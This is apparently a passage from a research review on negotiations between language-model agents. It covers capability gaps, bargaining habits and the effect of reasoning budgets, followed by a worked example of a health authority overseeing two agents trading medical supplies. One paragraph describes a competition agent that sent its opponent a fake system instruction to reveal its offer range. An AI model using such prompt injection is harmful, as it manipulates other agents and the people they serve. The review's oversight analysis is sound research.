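Better bargainers don't always stick to their budgets more reliably. In the simulated shopping negotiations, o3 was the best bargainer overall but exceeded its budget in 2.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and 11.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates come partly from a test that set the buyer's budget below the seller's cost, so the buyer should have walked away. Some buyers also revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

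Models also have different bargaining habits. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 opened at about three times its cost as a seller, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It won a high share of the surplus and still reached agreement often. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up about two thirds of the remaining surplus in each round and ended with only 24 per cent. These are correlations, but they suggest that a model could gain some of the advantage from a fixed habit of opening high and conceding slowly, without reasoning about its opponent.

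Habits also affect negotiations between leading models from different companies. In Liang and Xu's study, Gemini 3 Pro agents claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus in their first offers. Qwen3-Max sellers made passive counter-offers just above cost and kept only 27 per cent of the surplus against the other two leading models. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping them between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. An overseer who saw only the payoffs could mistake a difference in habits for a difference in capability.

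*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition that removed the capability gap by running every agent on GPT-4o-mini. Participants from around the world wrote the agents' prompts, and the agents haggled over furniture, a rental contract and a job offer in about 180,000 negotiations. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often but claimed less value when they did, while dominant agents claimed more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) adds that opponents walked away from one deliberately ruthless agent so often that it struggled to claim value.

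In Project Deal, by contrast, participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. This may be because a request in a short interview changes behaviour less than a prompt written to win a competition. The sample was also much smaller.

One of the competition's most successful agents at claiming value used prompt injection, a trick that works only on AI systems. It sent its opponent a fake system instruction to list three offers, from opening bid to final offer, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It then held out for the terms the opponent had revealed. This trick gives an agent an excellent model of its opponent without any inference, but it also earned the agent some of the lowest satisfaction ratings from its opponents. Anthropic did not set up an especially adversarial market, so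 tricks like this probably don't explain Opus's advantage there.

### More reasoning in the same model

Opus and Haiku differ in many ways besides the compute they use. Comparing one model at different reasoning lengths removes most of these differences. Liang and Xu did this with GPT-5.2, running 240 negotiations at each of three reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds to agreement | Surplus achieved | Surplus after the cost of delay | Buyer's share |
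|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the benefit came from moving from low to medium effort, which led to faster agreements. The differences in the buyer's share were not significant. Both agents in each negotiation used the same effort setting, so the experiment shows that two agents reach a deal sooner when both reason more, but not whether an agent gains by reasoning more than its opponent. Testing that would require GPT-5.2 at high effort to negotiate against GPT-5.2 at low effort, with each setting tried in both roles.

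Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of reasoning tokens and found that a larger budget did not reliably improve bargaining results. A moderate memory advantage does not necessarily help in the zero-sum automaton games either, but those results assume players who already make the best use of their memory, whereas a language model may use its extra tokens on the wrong question.

The competition among GPT-4o-mini agents suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. Before each negotiation, the overall winner had its agent work out in writing its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. This used more computation than bargaining straight away, but the prompt also supplied a method, so the result can't separate their effects. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose another use for extra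 computation, simulating the opponent during repeated negotiations.

An agent can also have more money than its opponents while running on the same model. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents bid against each other, and one had a larger budget. When all of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the richer agent won 84 per cent of contested rounds when its budget was full and 53 per cent when its budget was low, though its budget was rarely low. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent bid too much early on and ran out of money. The advantage of a larger budget can therefore last or disappear, depending on how well the model manages the money.

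A more capable model is also worth using only if its extra gains cover its extra running cost. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) subtracts the cost of running a model from its gains in five one-round games. Among eight openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 scored highest in four of the games. One was the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do, so reasoning about opponents adds cost without improving the bid. The ranking could easily change in a long negotiation over a large contract.

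### Whether the gaps shrink as models improve

Better models make fewer blunders. In Liang and Xu's tests, pairs of identical agents achieved 91.0 per cent of the possible surplus in the weakest group and 98.9 per cent in the strongest, where loss-making contracts disappeared. If a weaker agent loses mainly through such mistakes, improving both agents should narrow the gap. Help from outside the model can narrow it too. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that adding a structured procedure around a model helped weaker models a lot and leading ones much less. They also found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students in negotiations from an MBA course.

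Differences in how agents divide the surplus seem more persistent. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max almost never accepted a loss when they bargained with each other, but still got very different shares. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that systematic biases also persist in leading models and warns that stronger agents could exploit these biases. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but it compared only four models, and its conclusion conflicts with the much broader results of Zhang and colleagues.

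None of these comparisons tracks a fixed gap between stronger and weaker agents across model generations. Repeating Liang and Xu's pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini for each new leading model and its smaller version, with the same game and prompts, would show whether the 17-point difference is narrowing. An automatic check for loss-making deals would show how much of any change comes from better bargaining rather than fewer mistakes.

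## Choosing a model for forecasting and oversight

A hospital and a small clinic each use an AI agent to buy medical supplies. Both tend to over-order, so once a week for a year, each agent sells the other a batch of surplus stock. The hospital's agent runs on a provider's large model and can spend up to $10 a week on tokens. The clinic's agent runs on the same provider's small model and can spend up to 10 cents. Each week's two sales create a total gain of $400, which the agents divide by haggling over the two prices. An even split gives each side $200.

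After the agents settle the prices, each chooses which stock to ship. Sending boxes that are about to expire saves the sender $100 and costs the receiver $300. At even prices, this is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples, with payoffs in hundreds of dollars. The overseer is a health authority with less compute than the hospital.

The authority wants to know whether honest trade will last, how much the clinic will lose on price, whether the hospital's agent is out-thinking the clinic's, and what an upgrade would change. The table compares the bounded-player models' predictions with a plain statistical forecast based on past results between a large model and a small one.

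| Model | Honest trade | Clinic's loss on price | Out-thinking | After an upgrade | Data needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automata | Can last if neither agent can count to 52 | None without a vast memory advantage | Only with a vast memory advantage | More memory changes little | What each agent can look up | A steady price gap between agents with similar memory |
| Complexity costs | Lasts until an agent drops an unused check | Depends on what extra tokens would earn | No prediction | Cheaper tokens make checks more likely | Token use by task | Unused checks survive cost-cutting |
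| Limited lookahead | Lasts until the end comes into view | Largest on terms with delayed costs | Yes, if one agent looks further ahead | Cheating starts earlier | Replays with different delays | Delay makes no difference |
| Level-k | Level *k* cheats from week 53 − *k* | No direct prediction | Yes, if one agent is a step ahead | Cheating may start earlier | Replays against scripted partners | Beliefs about the partner make no difference |
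| Simulation | Lasts if the hospital verifiably copies the clinic's move | Up to about $10,400 a year | Offers sit just above the clinic's minimum | Old copies stop working | The clinic's model, prompt and notes | A working copy brings no better terms |
| Capability gap | No prediction | About $1,800 a year | Cannot separate reasoning from habit | Even split if both use the same model | Past results for the same pairing | A yearly share well above or below 41.5% |

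### Whether honest trade lasts

If both agents know which week is last and can work out the consequences, the only equilibrium outcome is cheating from week 1. Automaton models allow honest trade when the machines are too small to count to the end. For example, two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium over 52 weeks if neither may have more than 51 states. Language-model agents are far above that limit. A machine with a separate state for every history of the other side's shipments needs about 4.5 quadrillion states, but recording its current state takes only 52 bits, less than a short line of notes holds. With agents this large, the size limit has no effect and the model again predicts cheating from week 1.

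What an agent can look up still matters. If the clinic's agent sees only the last four weeks, it cannot carry out a threat to stop trading after the third bad shipment of the year. If neither agent knows when the arrangement ends, neither can reason backward from the last week. The authority can learn both facts by reading the agents' set-up, without running any tests.

A charge for counting weeks doesn't protect honest trade either. At 200 tokens a week, a year's log is about 10,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents at $10 per million, while cheating in the last week gains $100.

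Complexity costs matter more for inspections. Suppose the clinic's agent spends 5 cents a week checking photographs of expiry dates and never finds a problem. In Rubinstein's model, players drop any part of a machine that they never use, and the other player then starts to cheat. A check that prevents a $300 loss is worth 5 cents if more than one batch in 6,000 is bad, so the clinic should keep it. But someone who shortens the agent's instructions to save tokens may remove the check without doing that calculation. The authority can monitor whether spending on checks falls during the year.

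Level-k and limited lookahead both predict honest trade for most of the year and cheating near the end. With tit for tat as level 0, a level-3 agent starts cheating in week 50. So does an agent that looks three weeks ahead and otherwise values an unbroken record, because week 50 is the first week from which it can see the end. To tell the two models apart, the authority can replay the last weeks and tell the agent that its partner is a simple program that plays tit for tat. A level-k agent that believes this should wait until week 52 to cheat, while a lookahead agent that assumes its partner searches as it does should still start in week 50. Cheating that begins in week 10 would be evidence against both models. One replay should also make cheating in the last week unprofitable, to catch an agent that cheats at the end out of habit.

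The hospital can run a copy of the clinic's agent, but this protects honest trade only if the hospital verifiably commits to matching the clinic's move. Otherwise, the hospital gains $100 by cheating even when the copy ships good stock.

Completed deals are weak evidence that the trade is working well. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that agents ran out of time in only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of negotiations, but even the best model's overall score was far below the maximum because the agents missed many mutually useful trade-offs. An authority that counts only completed sales would also miss the expired boxes.

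### How much the clinic loses

The closest evidence for this case is Liang and Xu's pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. The smaller model got 35.2 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 47.7 per cent as a seller. The clinic buys and sells equally often, so a simple forecast of its share is the average, 41.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent against an equal. On a yearly gain of $20,800, the shortfall is about $1,800, or $17 per sale.

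This forecast assumes that both agents have similar instructions. In the same experiments, an agent whose prompt penalised delay heavily, facing one whose prompt penalised it only lightly, got about 26 per cent as a buyer and 33 per cent as a seller. Those shares would leave the clinic about $4,300 a year short of an even split, more than twice the estimated effect of the weaker model. The authority should therefore compare the prompts before attributing a shortfall to the weaker model.

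The forecast also depends on both models coming from the same company. Gemini 3 Pro buyers got 53.9 per cent of the surplus against copies of themselves but 66.7 per cent against the leading OpenAI and Alibaba models. A model's results against itself and its rank on a general benchmark are poor substitutes for results from the actual pairing.

Individual deals vary too much to reveal an $1,800 loss quickly. Judging from the test statistics Liang and Xu report for negotiations between leading models, the buyer's share typically varied by about 20 percentage points. At that level of variation, the authority would need about 22 weeks of trade for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the clinic's 8.5-point shortfall. It would also need to know what each batch was worth to both sides, because the price alone doesn't show how they divided the gain. By the end of the year, an average share outside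 roughly 38 to 45 per cent would be evidence against the forecast.

A moderate memory advantage brings no lasting gain in the zero-sum automaton games, but that result doesn't apply to haggling, where the clinic's agent may ask for too little.

Simulation could make the loss much larger. If the hospital has a working copy of the clinic's agent, it can try 20 offers on the copy for about $2 and send the least generous one the copy accepts. The clinic would then get little more than the minimum it would accept, and its shortfall could approach $10,400 a year. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents rarely turned knowledge of the other side's priorities into better terms, but trying offers on a copy requires much less skill.

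A limited-lookahead model can help find losses that come later than an agent looks ahead. The hospital might offer a discount of $20 a week for four weeks, followed by a surcharge of $5 a week for the other 48. An agent that looks four weeks ahead accepts because it counts an $80 gain, but it loses $160 over the year. Language models can do this sum when the contract states the terms, so the limited-lookahead model is more useful for finding costs that emerge through a series of offers and replies.

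### Whether the hospital's agent is out-thinking the clinic's

Deeper reasoning helps an agent only if it also judges its opponent correctly. Suppose the clinic's agent is at level 1 and plans to cheat only in week 52. The hospital's best reply is to cheat from week 51. This one-week lead costs the clinic $300 at even prices, far less than the forecast loss from haggling. A hospital agent that overestimates the clinic's level may start in week 48 instead. The clinic then retaliates from week 49, and the hospital earns $300 over the last five weeks instead of a possible $900.

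A level measured in another game is weak evidence about this trade. When Zhang and Sarkar's models had only a record of the opponent's past moves, they scored well in a request game and almost always failed in a demand game, partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. When the opponent did not reason at all, the models often reasoned several steps too far, even though they correctly identified its move. Within one game, level-k can still predict how behaviour should change when the agent learns something new about its partner.

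Any model in which agents best-respond has another problem. It predicts that the clinic will get better terms if it finds a second supplier, because it can then refuse a bad offer. But the agents in *LLM Rationalis?* mostly ignored this kind of leverage. Sellers in a weak position still opened very high, and agents conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. Cosentino and colleagues also found that a template for proposing exchanges made offers clearer but no more effective. Before treating good terms as a sign of deeper reasoning, the authority should check whether the hospital's offers change at all when the clinic's alternatives change.

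The clinic can test directly for a leak by drawing its minimum price at random from a narrow range each week and giving that price to its agent. The hospital's first offers shouldn't correlate with these minimums, because no amount of reasoning can reveal a random number before the negotiation starts. If they do, the hospital probably has access to the clinic's instructions. Later offers are less informative, since the clinic's agent may reveal the minimum while haggling.

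### What an upgrade changes

If the clinic switches to the hospital's model and budget, it pays an extra $9.90 a week, or about $515 a year. The capability-gap forecast predicts that the clinic will recover about $1,800, so the upgrade is worthwhile. The hospital loses most of what the clinic gains, because the better model mainly changes how they divide the surplus.

Paying for more reasoning on the same model is less certain to help. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, that performance may come to depend more directly on how much users spend each time they run a model. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning had no significant effect on the split, but they changed both sides' settings together, so the authority can't tell from their result what would happen if only the hospital's budget rose from $10 to $20.

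Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, note that users who reach a model through a provider's service may have limited control over updates. Suppose the provider replaces the clinic's model in week 20 and its average share of the gains changes by 8.5 points. Detecting the change from the division of the gains would take about 43 weeks of trade before it and 43 after, so the year would end first.

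Bargaining style may reveal a change of model sooner. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 agents and found that the agent's identity explained two to eight times as much variation in style as the type of opponent did. *The Illusion of Rationality* also reports that each model has a characteristic way of negotiating. The authority could run the same few practice negotiations every month and look for changes in opening offers or how often the agent walks away. The opponents in *TERMS-Bench* reacted similarly to every agent, so the differences may be harder to see in live trade. Editing the prompt could also change an agent's style even if the model stays the same.

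After an agent is updated, its measured reasoning level, a forecast share or an earlier copy of it is unreliable until someone tests it again. Predictions based on the terms of trade last longer, because an agent that knows which week is the last still has a reason to cheat, and it still can't predict a secret random number.

### Recording versions and budgets

The authority cannot follow all the reasoning of an agent with a larger compute budget, but some checks need very little compute. If both sides report their costs and values, a short program can reject any sale that loses money for either. This check matters most with weak models. In Liang and Xu's tests, at least one side lost money in 36.2 per cent of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini.

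For each sale, the authority should also record the model version, reasoning setting, prompt version and tokens used. This makes 208 short entries a year for the two agents. Keeping the record takes negligible compute, but the provider has to cooperate, because it may change a model without renaming it.

Researchers and public bodies have proposed infrastructure for such records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add certificates for an agent's properties and a way to link the agent to a legally responsible person or company. They acknowledge that someone could steal an identifier or use leaked activity records to choose targets. Identifiers are also of little use unless other parties recognise them. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to underinvest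 in shared tools for monitoring and incident reporting, and see this as a possible reason for government support.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on AI agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include and how to make its logs tamper-proof. Their proposed project focuses on agents inside an organisation and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The hospital could use the resulting guidance to track its own agent, but not to find out which model the clinic was using.

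Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, now summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's agent initiatives are not binding but that its frameworks often influence procurement standards. The health authority can act before a standard exists by making version records and notice of updates a condition of joining the exchange.

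### Swapping the models and scripting the partner

Rerunning the trade with the models swapped would show their effect sooner than watching the trade for a year. On Liang and Xu's averages, the clinic's share would rise from 41.5 to 58.5 per cent if the clinic had the large model and the hospital had the small one. Because swapping doubles the effect, replaying 11 weeks with each assignment would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The 22 weeks would cost about $222 in tokens.

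Anthropic's Project Deal used parallel markets in a similar way, and its data show why the replays should use the same goods. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items, the estimated effect of the buyer's model was only $2.45.

To run the replays, the authority needs both agents' prompts and each side's private values, which the hospital and the clinic may not want to share. It also has to start every replay from the same record, because a different deal in week 3 can change what the agents do in week 4. If one agent is better at finding trading partners in the real market, a replay between two fixed partners won't measure that advantage.

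The authority can test the agent's end-of-year play separately, using scripted partners of known depth. It gives the agent a record of 46 honest weeks and lets it trade for the last six. One partner plays tit for tat throughout, so the agent's most profitable reply is to start cheating in week 52. Another plays tit for tat until it cheats in week 52, so the most profitable reply is to start in week 51. A third cheats from week 51, so the most profitable reply is to start in week 50. An agent that starts in week 50 against all three isn't adjusting to its partner.

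Running this test 20 times with each partner takes 360 agent-weeks. At the agents' usual budgets, that would cost $36 for the clinic's agent but $3,600 for the hospital's, so the authority might test the hospital's agent only a few times. The agent being tested also needs a way to learn the partner's plan, such as a description or records of earlier years. Otherwise the three partners look identical until week 51, and the test measures only what the agent assumes.

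The agents' written reasoning is easier to obtain but is weaker evidence. When the models in Zhang and Sarkar's study saw an opponent's past moves, DeepSeek v4 Pro mentioned that the opponent was reasoning about its choice in 65.7 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6.0 per cent. All four models scored higher in trials where they mentioned this. The size of the difference is uncertain because of the scoring problem in those games, and easier trials may have led to both the remarks and the right answers.

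Two companies that build competing agents may refuse to test them together to protect commercial information. Hammond and colleagues suggest governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through AI safety institutes. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring how agents of different capability perform against each other in controlled conditions. If someone published such results for common pairings and updated them after each release, a small overseer could use them instead of paying for its own replays.

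### Telling the weaker side

Project Deal suggests that the clinic may not notice its disadvantage, since participants rated deals made by the weaker model as equally fair. Telling the clinic which model the hospital uses is easy and may prompt the clinic to upgrade. But the clinic can't tell from the model's name alone how much it stands to lose. A statement such as "Agents like yours get about 41 per cent against this one" would be more useful, provided the figure comes from tests of the same pairing.

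Chan and colleagues suggest certifying agents' capability so that users can avoid stronger agents, which may be better at manipulating theirs. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses similar proposals to match agents of equal capability or provide baseline services, but expresses doubt that a solution will come easily. Even with the weaker agent, the clinic gains about $8,600 a year from trading with the hospital, so avoiding the hospital would lose it far more than the $1,800 it was trying to recover. Matching makes sense if the clinic can easily find a partner with an equally capable agent and the same goods.

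Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often performed no checks. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The authority should therefore test some certified agents itself. It should also be careful about disclosing the clinic's exact model and prompt to the hospital, since that would make the clinic's agent easier to copy.

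Legal remedies are a poor fit for this kind of loss. Sharp and colleagues observe that an agent's disadvantages can accumulate without any single, clearly defined wrong, and a court is unlikely to act on a $17 loss from one sale. They discuss providing a public agent or subsidizing private ones to guarantee everyone a basic level of quality. Here, a subsidy of $515 a year would cover the clinic's upgrade. Liability is more relevant to a shipment of expired stock, but Hammond and colleagues warn that even then it may be unclear whether the developer or the user of an agent is responsible.

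### Alarms when no model fits

The authority can raise an alarm when the trade departs from every pattern it considers plausible. Examples include cheating in week 20 when the agents have a long honest record and no reason to expect the arrangement to end, and first offers that track the clinic's secret minimum. The authority should write down the expected range for each measure before the year begins, because it could find a model to fit almost any behaviour afterwards.

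A weekly check that wrongly raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing the weekly rate to 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to 5 per cent, but the check then misses more real problems. A shortage during a flu outbreak could also trigger an alarm even though both agents are behaving sensibly.

The response should therefore be mild at first. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, a player that ruled out every model of its opponent refused all further offers. If a false alarm led the clinic to do this halfway through the year, the two sides together would lose $10,400. Pausing for one week while a person checks the records would cost them at most $400. Hammond and colleagues mention similar circuit breakers in financial markets, which automatically halt trading after extreme price movements. Chan and colleagues also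 propose ways to undo an agent's actions, which would suit this exchange if the receiver could return a bad batch within a few days.

Alarms work best for sudden or large changes. An average loss of $17 per sale is too small to stand out from normal variation, and an agent that worsened its offers by 1 per cent a month might never trigger a weekly check. The authority can look for slow changes by repeating the swapped-model test every quarter, which costs about $890 a year for this pair of agents.
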